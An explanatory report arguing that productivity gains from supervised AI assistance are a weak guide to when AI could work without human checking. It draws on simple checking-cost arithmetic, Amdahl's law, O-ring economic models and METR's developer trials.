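# Why productivity gains from AI assistance poorly predict progress toward full autonomy

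## Two kinds of evidence about AI at work

Most of the evidence about artificial intelligence (AI) at work concerns how much faster people such as programmers, writers or scientists work when they use it. Many forecasters want to know when AI will do such work with nobody directing or checking it. Evidence on that is harder to find, so people often use the speed-up as a guide. How reliable that guide is depends on what the people were doing while the AI helped them.

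Suppose an office's editor takes five hours to write a report, so ten reports take her fifty. The office then starts using an AI system to draft all ten. She spends an hour reading each draft, approves seven, and finds three so bad that she rewrites them from scratch, at five hours each. The ten reports now take her twenty-five hours, ten for reading and fifteen for rewriting, so the office can produce twice as many reports in the same time.

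The doubling is real, but it measures only the editor's time and doesn't show what would happen without her. Three reports in ten would go out wrong. Whether that led to embarrassment or a lawsuit would depend on the errors, which nobody recorded because she fixed them first. Nobody can work out the number of bad drafts from the doubling, either. Suppose only one draft in ten were bad, but the drafts were so dense that each took two hours to read. The editor would again spend twenty-five hours on ten reports (twenty reading and five rewriting), and output would again double. A manager with only the output figures could not tell an office where 70% of the drafts are sound from one where 90% are.

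### The basic terms

*Supervised assistance* is AI work that a person directs, checks and can correct before it takes effect. *Full autonomy* is AI work in which no person checks or corrects individual pieces.

*Uplift* is the factor by which AI raises the output or speed of the people who use it. The office has an uplift of 2, which is high but plausible. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, surveyed technical workers about their AI tools. It asked separately about speed and about value, meaning what the worker, the team or its leadership would find valuable. METR reports that the 349 respondents gave a median change in value of 1.4 to 2 times, but says there are reasons to doubt the size of this change.

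The productivity gain from AI is hard to state as a single number, because people change what they do once AI makes some tasks faster. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), each of which takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request and doesn't change the time for a document. The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. But the engineer still works eight hours, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken twelve hours without AI. Measured on this new work, the uplift is 1.5. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises by a factor of about 1.41. In a more extreme version, where AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, the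 uplift is 1.67 on the old work and 3 on the new work, and value rises by a factor of 2.24.

In both versions, AI doesn't help the engineer with documents. Without the engineer, half the work of the original day would go undone, whichever uplift figure is quoted.

The *unassisted success rate* is the share of attempted tasks that an AI completes acceptably with no human intervention. In the office, it is 70% if the editor approved those seven drafts without changes and was right to do so. This rate directly measures how well AI works alone, but it is easy to confuse with the success rate of people using AI. For example, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on the company's own staff, coding agents (AI systems that write and run code over many steps) were succeeding more often at the tasks researchers gave them. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful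 tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention.

A later OpenAI estimate covers only work that agents finished without intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March 2026, and 46% in October. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves finished models to users.

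### Degrees of autonomy

Many arrangements fall between the editor who reads every line and the office with no editor. The editor might read one report in five, only those that an automatic check flags, or none until a client complains. These arrangements differ in who checks the work, how often, and who bears the consequences when a mistake gets through.

Engineers have graded such arrangements for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines remotely. The best-known scale today is the six-level one for cars in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International. According to SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), the person is driving and must constantly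 supervise at Levels 0 to 2, while at Level 3 the system drives but can call on the person to take over. At Levels 4 and 5 the system never requires anyone to take over, and only Level 5 covers all roads and conditions.

These levels describe roles, not skill. Under SAE's definitions, a driver who stops watching the road with a Level 1 system engaged still has the role of driver, even while neglecting it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make the same separation for software in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They argue that the developer chooses the level and can do so independently of what the agent is capable of. A very capable agent that must ask before each action has low autonomy, while a mediocre one can run by itself on small, well-defined jobs. How closely people supervise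 an AI is therefore weak evidence of how skilled it is, and its skill has to be measured separately.

### From faster workers to absent ones

This report examines the inference that, roughly, AI has already sped people up a great deal and the speed-up is growing, so AI will soon do the work alone. Serious forecasters use a more careful version. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, who belong to a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, made coding uplift their favourite method for predicting an "automated coder" (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They define this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

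Their simplest model assumes that uplift minus one, the gain over working without AI, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time of writing, a doubling every five months, and an uplift of 20 at the finish. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, reaching the finish in May 2028.

Three months later, the group's forecast dates were much earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Mainly on that basis, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating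 AI research right now*, inferred from the same METR findings, with much uncertainty, that AI was multiplying researchers' labour about tenfold, and that a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year.

This kind of reasoning has some merit because uplift and unassisted success both improve when a more capable model writes fewer bad drafts. If the office gets a model that spoils one draft in ten instead of three, and reading still takes an hour, the editor's work falls from twenty-five hours to fifteen. Uplift rises from 2 to 3.3, and the unassisted success rate rises from 70% to 90%. OpenAI's figures fit this pattern. During 2026 its researchers contributed code faster and ran more experiments, and the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished alone doubled.

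Very large uplifts are even better evidence. An editor who needs an hour to read each report can never get past an uplift of 5, however good the drafts are. An uplift of 20 would leave her fifteen minutes per report for everything, so the AI must be doing nearly all the work under very light checking (unless the figure is inflated by tasks nobody would have bothered with before, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks"). One reason Lifland and colleagues like uplift is that they find it much easier to say what uplift an automated coder would produce than what time horizon it would have. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes with a stated probability.

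A supervisor hides the failures that determine whether an AI could work alone. The editor stops bad drafts from going out, so the better she is at her job, the less anyone outside can learn about the AI from what the office sends out. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, call human review a "reliability backstop", and observe that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable alone. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. Accuracy rose, but they found only small gains in reliability, meaning such things as getting the same result twice or coping with a reworded instruction. One of their measures, whether an agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures, is close to the editor's job. It has generally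 improved in simulated customer service. On GAIA, a test of general assistant work such as looking things up on the web, it has not noticeably improved, and some of the most recent models did worse. An office without an editor needs another way to pick out the three bad drafts, and AI that writes more good ones does not automatically provide it. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow base, and stronger models have appeared since.

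Both arguments can be right. Because uplift and the unassisted success rate share a common cause, when uplift rises, the unassisted success rate has probably risen too. But the rise in uplift is little help in estimating how far the AI still is from being good enough to leave alone. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same point about benchmarks, which can show that the automation of AI research is getting closer without showing how far off it is.

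Chan and colleagues propose giving the same tasks to people alone, to AI alone, and to people working with AI. The AI-alone group is optional for measuring uplift but necessary for judging autonomy. If people with AI still outperform AI alone, the people are contributing something, which may be checking, depending on how the teams worked. Chan and colleagues also propose that companies track how much AI-generated work turns out to be defective, broken down by how closely anyone had reviewed it. In the office, the editor could start by logging each fault before she fixes it, which would take a few minutes a day and recover much of the information missing from the doubling figure.

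### Feasible, permitted, and when

Arguments about autonomy tend to mix up three questions: whether AI could do the work well enough with nobody checking, whether anyone will permit and pay for that, and when it will happen.

Showing that AI can do a task alone doesn't settle whether companies will use it that way. After Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview achieved a record METR result in May 2026, Pethokoukis (2026) argued in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that such a record would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. Price also matters. METR has a measure of the point at which AI agents become more expensive than people, but The Decoder, an AI news site, notes that perhaps its biggest limitation is that the study tested AI working entirely alone. A company choosing between an agent and a person would usually also consider using the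 two together, which may be cheaper than using either alone.

Employers can also let AI work unsupervised before it does the work reliably. The office might let its AI send internal memos unread at a 70% success rate, since a bad memo does little harm, but still have the editor check court filings at 99.9%.

Uplift also changes this calculation, and it can strengthen the case for either keeping the editor's review or skipping it. Without AI, she spent five hours on each report. At an uplift of 2 she spends two and a half hours, and at an uplift of 10 she spends half an hour, so removing her saves less time as uplift rises. The office has to weigh that saving against the mistakes she would have caught, and it might reasonably keep her on well after the AI could manage alone. But if drafts arrive faster than she can read them, her reading limits output, and the temptation to skip it grows.

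Uplift is especially tempting as evidence about timing because it comes with a growth rate, and the resulting dates are sensitive to that rate. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time was a compromise. Anthropic's surveys of its own employees suggested about three and a half months, after a correction for one unusually strong model. With that figure, the simple model finishes around November 2027 instead of May 2028, a six-month difference based on employees' impressions of how much faster they work.

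The forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues assumed in August that development would go as fast as technically feasible, and in November that there would be no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their dates are therefore for when a system could exist. When a company will let one work unchecked also depends on its managers, insurers and regulators, and measurements of uplift contain almost no information about them.

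## How human checking turns unreliable output into saved time

Three numbers are enough to describe the editor's office. T is the time a task takes by hand. The checking cost, c, is the time a supervisor needs to find out whether the AI's work is right, and for simplicity it also includes the time she spends giving instructions. The chance that the AI's work is acceptable is p. The supervisor pays c every time, and when the work is bad she also does the task herself, so her expected time per task is

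c + (1 − p)T.

Her gain is T divided by that sum. In the office, T was five hours, c was one hour and p was 0.7, so the time per report was two and a half hours and the gain was 2.

### One task, with better and better AI

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 10 minutes to delegate and check.

| AI success rate | Supervisor's time per task | Gain | Bad results per 1,000 tasks if nobody checks |
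|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 28 minutes | 2.1 | 300 |
| 90% | 16 minutes | 3.8 | 100 |
| 99% | 10.6 minutes | 5.7 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 10.06 minutes | 6.0 | 1 |

Going from 99% to 99.9% removes nine in ten of the failures that would matter if nobody were checking. It saves the supervisor 32 seconds. Dividing everything by T makes the reason easier to see:

gain = 1 / (c/T + (1 − p)).

The denominator is the sum of two fractions, the share of the original time spent on checking (here a sixth, or 17%) and the failure rate. When the AI fails on 30% of tasks, the failure rate is the larger of the two, so improving the AI raises the gain considerably. Once the failure rate is far below 17%, checking takes up nearly all the remaining time, and even a perfect AI cannot raise the gain above 6.

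A forecaster who knows the gain and the checking time can in principle solve for p, but the estimate is unreliable when failures are rare, which is when it would be most useful. With a measured gain of 5.66, the AI fails 1% of the time if delegating and checking takes exactly ten minutes, 1.8% if it takes nine and a half, and 0.17% if it takes ten and a half. An error of half a minute in either direction therefore covers an elevenfold range of failure rates, and few time sheets are precise enough to rule it out.

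In *GDPval*, OpenAI researchers (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gave AI models tasks that professionals in 44 occupations had drawn from their own jobs, then asked experts to compare the results with human work without knowing which was which. On 220 of these tasks, doing the work by hand took 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's result took 109. GPT-5 beat the human version 39% of the time. Dividing the human's time by the model's gives a speed-up of 90, but if an expert reviews each result and redoes the ones that fall short, the speed-up is only 1.12. The older GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of the time, has a higher raw speed-up of 327. With review and repair, that drops to 0.87, which means it would have slowed the experts down.

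Models have improved a great deal since then. But if review still took 109 minutes, even a perfect model that answered instantly would make these experts only 3.7 times as fast.

A supervisor can also ask the AI to try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p and each check takes time c, she needs 1/p attempts on average and spends c/p checking them. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a worker who uses AI for one step of a job this way in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. If checks take ten minutes and the AI is wrong half the time, she spends an average of 20 minutes per task. That triples her output, even though nobody would let the AI work unsupervised.

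Both a first attempt and a retry save time when p is greater than c/T, which is about 27% in the *GDPval* figures. Unlimited retries raise GPT-5's speed-up from 1.12 to 1.39 and lower GPT-4o's from 0.87 to 0.46. The assumption that attempts are independent is crude, though. An AI that has misread a task may misread it again, while a supervisor who has seen the mistake can write better instructions.

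The formula also treats every failure alike, counting only the time needed to redo the task. When experts rated the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's, they most often called it acceptable but weaker. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", which includes work that gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. A supervisor who catches both kinds of failure spends no more time redoing the catastrophic work than the merely weaker work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes. That omission is tolerable if somebody is reviewing the work, but the missing information is much of what anyone would want to know before removing the reviewer.

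### When checking costs as much as doing

A reliable AI can also save a supervisor little or no time. If the one-hour task takes 55 minutes to delegate and check, an AI with a 99% success rate makes her only 1.08 times as productive. If delegating and checking take 60 minutes, the AI slows her down slightly.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey calls this burden a "verification tax" in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). He argues that it is heaviest where mistakes have serious consequences and it is hard to tell whether the output is correct, because the checker then needs the expertise that the AI was meant to supply. His example is the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed an emergency motion containing invented citations. The firm's review missed them, and opposing counsel found them.

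The problem is older than language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. The paper also describes a more extreme case in industrial plants, where engineers install an automatic controller because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, then ask an operator to check its decisions, which the operator cannot do in real time. Such a controller could be good enough to run alone and still save its supervisor no time, so a small gain from supervised use is weak evidence that an AI is unreliable.

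### People choose what to delegate

So far we have treated p as a property of the AI and the task, but in real offices it also depends on which tasks people hand over.

Suppose a worker has a hundred one-hour tasks, each taking ten minutes to delegate and check. The AI succeeds on 95% of the forty tasks of one kind and 10% of the sixty tasks of another. She can tell the two kinds apart, so she delegates only the forty. The AI's recorded success rate is 95%, but it would have been 44% if she had delegated everything.

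Suppose a better model then succeeds on half of the sixty harder tasks, so she now saves more time by delegating all hundred. Her gain rises from about 1.5 to about 2, while the success rate in her records drops from 95% to 68% because it now includes the harder tasks. Anyone judging by that rate alone would wrongly conclude that the AI had got worse.

Something like this probably affects the figures in Anthropic's fourth Economic Index report, published in January 2026. The company took a million conversations from its chat service and a million records from its API, which lets other software call the model. It had Claude estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the AI had succeeded. The success rate fell to 50% at tasks that would take a person 3.5 hours in the API data and, by extrapolation, about 19 hours in the chat data. On METR's fixed set of software tasks, the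 comparable figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the sample, was 2 hours.

Anthropic gives two reasons for the gap. In a chat, users can split a long task into pieces and correct the AI after each one, so the 19-hour figure partly reflects the users' work. In both settings, people also bring tasks they expect to work, so the observed success rates may be higher than they would be across all tasks. The API records are single exchanges that users can't correct midway, so the difference between 3.5 and 2 hours is a slightly clearer hint of this selection. But that difference could also arise because the two sets of tasks differ and because Claude graded Claude's work.

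Users also keep adjusting how they use AI. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that people chose the company's most capable class of model more often for better-paid kinds of work, and that longer-standing users had more success. Some of the AI's apparent success rate therefore reflects users' skill in choosing the task and the tool.

Selection isn't a problem if the question is whether AI could do those forty tasks alone, and the worker's records are fairly good evidence for answering it. But somebody had to sort the hundred tasks first. An autonomous system can do without that person only if the sorting is easy to do in advance, for instance because the tasks suited to AI all arrive through the same web form.

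### From a task to a job

Most jobs include tasks that AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes faster by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

This is Amdahl's law. *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (Amdahl, 1967) discussed computers that split a calculation among many processors. According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), Amdahl estimated that about 40% of the instructions in real programs had to run one after another. He thought engineers might halve this share but would probably never cut it to a third, and concluded that parallel computing could make programs at most five to seven times faster.

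Speeding up 90% of a job without limit therefore makes the whole job at most ten times faster. Human checking lowers that limit. If the 90% consists of the one-hour tasks above, which become at most 6 times faster with checking, the whole job becomes at most 4 times faster. Raising the AI's reliability from 99% to 99.9% increases the speedup for the whole job only from 3.9 to 4.0 times.

Even with the full tenfold gain, the job still cannot run without a person. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. The economist Joshua Gans discusses the remark in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the same year, and considers a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents. She might spend the freed hours on strategy and serve more clients, or her firm might need fewer lawyers, but in both cases a lawyer still does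 the last tenth of the work.

By the same arithmetic, a small gain doesn't show that full autonomy is far off. In one occupation, AI might instantly do 90% of the work, with the rest being face-to-face negotiation that no current system can handle. In another, it might instantly do 50%, with the next model able to do the rest. Work in the first occupation would go ten times as fast and work in the second only twice as fast, yet the second would be much closer to running without people. The gain grows with the share of the work AI does, but full autonomy comes only when AI can do the hardest part of what is left.

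*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, gives another reason for small early gains. People often get better at one task by doing related ones, so a worker may keep doing some tasks that a machine could do as practice for the tasks it can't. In the paper's model, automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks adds little or nothing to output, and automating the rest adds more.

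### Weak links

Amdahl's law treats the parts of a job as blocks of time. In a related family of economic models, the parts also affect each other's value. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) describes production in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can spoil the product. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the simplest version, the value of the product is the quality of every task multiplied together. If nine tasks are done perfectly and the tenth is done half as well, the product loses half its value, and the other nine tasks can't make up for it.

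In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over some of her tasks, she spends the freed time on the others and does them better. Suppose a machine does nine of her ten tasks exactly as well as she did. She can now spend all day on the tenth, so the product improves, and anyone comparing output before and after would credit the AI with a gain that came partly from her extra attention. Removing her would lose that gain and leave the tenth task undone. In their model, partial automation can even raise labour income, because it makes the remaining human tasks more valuable.

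Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea to whole economies. They assume that tasks are poor substitutes for each other, with an "elasticity of substitution" below one. If the elasticity is exactly one half and the tasks have equal weight, output is

Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …),

where Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the outputs of the separate tasks. This has the same form as Amdahl's law. With two tasks at 1 each, total output is one half. Making the first task infinitely productive raises the total to 1, the same doubling as before. However many tasks become infinitely productive, total output can't exceed that of the scarcest one.

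Jones and Tonetti estimate what would have happened in the United States if private businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 while machines kept improving at their actual rates. Of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) between 1950 and 2023, 87% would have disappeared. This suggests that most of the benefit came from machines taking on new tasks rather than getting better at tasks they already did. They used queries to ChatGPT to estimate which tasks were automated and when, a step they themselves call heroic.

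They then project the model forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, but only once the last weak links are automated. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace entire research staffs decades earlier, so they would reject both timelines. They could still accept that the largest gains come at the end. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) uses matrix inversion to illustrate a weak link. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

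Anthropic applied both kinds of correction to its estimate of how much Claude could raise American productivity growth. The raw time savings implied an extra 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade. Discounting them by the AI's success rate reduced this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points. Accounting for bottlenecks instead, by assuming an elasticity of one half, reduced it to between 0.7 and 0.9. The two corrections together removed more than half of the estimated gain, leaving 0.6 to 0.8 points.

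### The supervisor changes too

The formula assumes that the supervisor catches every bad result. Bainbridge, writing mostly about chemical plants and aircraft, explains why this gets harder as the machine improves. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators also stop monitoring a system properly once it has worked well for a long time. Managers sometimes make them keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

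Reading an AI's drafts is more active than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply, but the habit of trusting whatever has worked so far very likely does. Let v be the share of bad results that a supervisor catches. If an AI succeeds 90% of the time and a careful reader catches 95% of its failures (v = 0.95), 5 bad results in every 1,000 get through. If the AI improves to 99%, so that it fails a tenth as often, but the reader relaxes and catches only half of its failures (v = 0.5), 5 in 1,000 still get through.

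On the one-hour task, the careful reader spends ten minutes checking and has a productivity gain of 3.8. If the relaxed reader skims for two minutes, her gain is 26. The office would report a very large improvement, even though its clients would receive as many bad results as before.

The supervisor's own ability can also decline. Bainbridge observed that manual skills deteriorate without use and that knowledge is harder to recall when people seldom need it. Operators usually take over from a machine because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual but have had less practice. Bainbridge worried that plants were relying on former manual operators whose skills the next generation would never acquire, and concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

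Lost skill increases T in the formula. If the editor loses so much skill that the one-hour task takes her 90 minutes by hand, an AI with a 70% success rate gives her a gain of 2.4 instead of 2.1. The same AI appears more helpful because she has become worse at working without it.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of case studies, finds that technology became faster and more reliable in the decades after Bainbridge's paper, but the problems she described remained. The review relies on published or reported cases, so it cannot show how widespread the problems are.

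### When people stop checking

A good argument in defense of uplift is that checking time limits the gain, and people spend less time checking when they find that an AI deserves more trust. Suppose the ten minutes fall to one. An AI that succeeds 70% of the time now gives a gain of 3.2, one at 99% gives 38, and one at 99.9% gives 57. The improvement from 99% to 99.9%, which barely affected the gain when checks took ten minutes, is now easy to see. When checking takes very little time, the gain is close to one divided by the failure rate.

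High gains therefore limit how often the AI can fail, as well as how long checking can take. At an uplift of 20, Kokotajlo's finishing line, a supervisor who redoes every failed task by hand can reject at most 5% of the work. She can reject more if the AI retries failed work without taking much of her time, and the limit doesn't cover errors that nobody notices.

In a model by Demirer and colleagues, a worker can check each step of a job separately or let the AI run several steps in a row and check only the last result. Suppose a job has three steps, each of which takes an hour by hand or ten minutes to check, and the AI succeeds on 90% of attempts at each step. Checking each step and retrying failures takes 33 minutes on average. Checking only the final result, and rerunning all three steps whenever it is wrong, takes 14. The speedup over working by hand rises from 5.4 times to 13 times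 with no change in the AI. Below a success rate of about 58% per step, the single check is slower because the whole chain fails too often.

As a result, an AI can improve for some time with little effect on how a firm works, then cross a threshold at which the firm drops several checks at once. Demirer and colleagues find some support for the model in data on how people use Claude, where the steps AI performs are next to each other in a workflow more often than expected by chance. Gans and Goldfarb also predict that firms will automate in bundles even when the technology improves smoothly. A forecaster who extends a smooth curve of past gains could easily miss such a jump.

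But an unchecked step can still be unreliable. In one of their numerical examples, the cheapest arrangement is a chain of three steps in which the AI succeeds at the middle step only 30% of the time and nobody checks that step. The firm can tolerate this because a person checks the end of the chain and sends bad results back. If an AI company reports that people no longer review some part of its work, it matters whether they still review the final output.

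Whether it makes sense to drop the last check depends on how much damage a bad result would do. Let L be the damage from an undetected failure, measured in minutes of the supervisor's time. The average loss per task is (1 − p)L if the AI is left alone and c + (1 − p)T if it is supervised. For the one-hour task with ten-minute checks, assuming the supervisor catches every failure, an AI that succeeds 99% of the time is worth leaving alone if L is less than about 18 hours. At 99.9%, the limit is about 168 hours, or a month of working days. Going from 99% to 99.9% saves the supervisor only 32 seconds per task when she checks the work, but it raises the acceptable damage from a failure nearly tenfold.

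People will often relax their checking before anyone has done this calculation, so a rise in uplift is much better evidence if the organisation measured its error rate before it stopped checking. Anthropic expects tasks to move from chat to the API as they become more reliable. Such a move would show growing trust, but people can also trust a system more than its reliability justifies. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) studies how many expert evaluations an organisation needs before it can release a chosen share of AI answers without review. Its theorem gives a number that is guaranteed to be enough, and that number grows with the inverse square of the safety margin, the gap between the error rate the organisation will tolerate and the AI's actual rate. If the limit is 1% and the AI's true error rate is 0.5%, the margin is half a percentage point. At a true rate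 of 0.9%, the margin is a fifth of that, and this part of the requirement is 25 times as large.

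## What productivity studies and whole-job tests measure

Productivity studies measure how much more work people get done with AI. Whole-job tests give an AI a complete piece of work to do without help, then measure how often the result is good enough. Both kinds of study report percentages, which makes them look more comparable than they are.

### Three measures of uplift

The engineer who splits the day between documents and pull requests could truthfully report an uplift of 33%, 41% or 50% from the same AI tool. METR calls these figures the uplift on old tasks, the uplift in value and the uplift on new tasks. Under some simplifying assumptions, they always come in the same order:

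uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

The old-task figure counts only the time saved on a typical day's work from before AI, so it leaves out the benefit of the four extra pull requests the engineer can now write. The new-task figure counts the full time those would take by hand, which overstates the benefit, because an engineer without AI would not have chosen that mix of work. Economists have the same problem when they measure the cost of living. If apples become cheap, people buy more of them, so pricing last year's shopping list understates how much better off they are, and pricing this year's list overstates it.

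The gap between the measures can be very large when AI makes a long task quick. Suppose the engineer works 40 hours a week and spends one of them getting an AI to build a dashboard that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The other 39 hours of work are unchanged. The week's work would have taken 119 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is almost 3. But if the engineer would have given up at most two hours for the dashboard, the week is worth no more than 41 hours of ordinary work, and the uplift in value is at most 2.5%. METR calls tasks like the dashboard, which are worth doing only because AI has made them quick, "Cadillac tasks".

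The dashboard is some evidence of autonomy, since the AI did two weeks' work with an hour of supervision. But people seldom check carefully for mistakes in something they barely needed. A high uplift from Cadillac tasks therefore shows that AI can attempt long jobs, but is much weaker evidence of how often it gets them right.

METR suspects that a related problem inflates Tamkin and McCrory's (2025) estimate that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by roughly 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that it made those tasks about five times faster. They then multiplied 11% by the natural logarithm of 5. The calculation assumes that all work in a category speeds up as much as the requests people actually send. If translators mostly give Claude the paragraphs it handles best, the true gain could be far smaller.

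### METR's trials with experienced developers

The ordering of the three measures also assumes that people know how much AI helps them with each task. A METR trial run between February and June 2025 gives good reason to doubt this. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real issues, such as bugs, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each issue.

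The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. After finishing the work, the developers thought AI had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, as METR (2026) restates the result.

The slowdown finding is out of date because the tools have changed so much. The mistaken impressions still matter because forecasters still rely on surveys that ask people how much faster AI makes them. For example, Kokotajlo drew on surveys of Anthropic's employees to estimate the doubling time for uplift.

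The slowdown was not good evidence about autonomy either, because no group in the trial had AI working alone. The result cannot show whether the AI failed at the tasks or did them adequately while its user spent too long prompting, waiting and checking.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more).

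METR believes these figures understate the gain, because the developers and tasks that AI helped most were often missing from the study. Some developers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged them. Between 30% and 50% of participating developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

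A trial can greatly understate uplift if developers leave out even a few of the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks that AI shortens by 5%, and one 20-hour task that AI shortens to two hours. The ten tasks take 38 hours by hand and about 19 with AI, an uplift of 2. If the developer submits only the nine short tasks, the trial records an uplift of 1.05. METR thinks the bias is more limited than in this example, since most developers and tasks stayed in, but it is probably missing many of the heaviest users of AI.

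Timing individual tasks had also become difficult. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and could not easily say how long each task had taken. Others left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks.

METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how much more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is more confident about the direction and credits recent models with "material acceleration", but it calls this kind of trial unreliable. A later estimate for Anthropic staff is higher. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from the amount of code the company merges that researcher uplift there was above 2, though some colleagues disagree.

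The developers' refusal to work without AI suggests that they value it highly, but it doesn't show that AI could do their jobs. Many would presumably also refuse to work without a search engine.

### Who gains most

One theory is that productivity studies disagree because the gain from AI depends on how skilled the worker is compared with the model. AI lifts people towards its own level, so weak workers gain a lot and strong ones gain little or even lose time.

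Two large early studies fit this theory. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,179 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. Novices gained 34%, while the most experienced and skilled agents hardly gained, apparently because the assistant spread the best agents' habits to everyone else. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of three field experiments involving 4,867 software developers. Those with an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, and recent hires gained more. METR's 2025 trial, in which experts worked on code they knew well, would then be an extreme case of the same pattern.

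But these studies also used different tools, kinds of work and measures of output, any of which could produce the same pattern. METR's second trial allows a slightly fairer comparison, because everyone in it worked during the same period. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones, where long experience should matter less. If the theory is right, they should have gained more than the returning developers, but their estimated gain was smaller. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the intervals around the two estimates overlap so much.

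The speed-up also depends on the task. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) re-analysed the same data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The highest estimate for any one developer was 25%, but the highest of many noisy estimates would look large even if everyone had gained equally.

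The theory is reasonable as a rule about novices and experts doing the same job with the same tool, but weaker as an explanation of every difference between studies. Where it holds, it makes productivity gains a worse guide to how close AI is to full autonomy. Suppose an AI wrote replies to customers as well as the company's best agent. Its advice would teach that agent nothing, so the agent's work might not improve, just as if the AI were useless. A large gain for novices might mostly reflect how much they had to learn.

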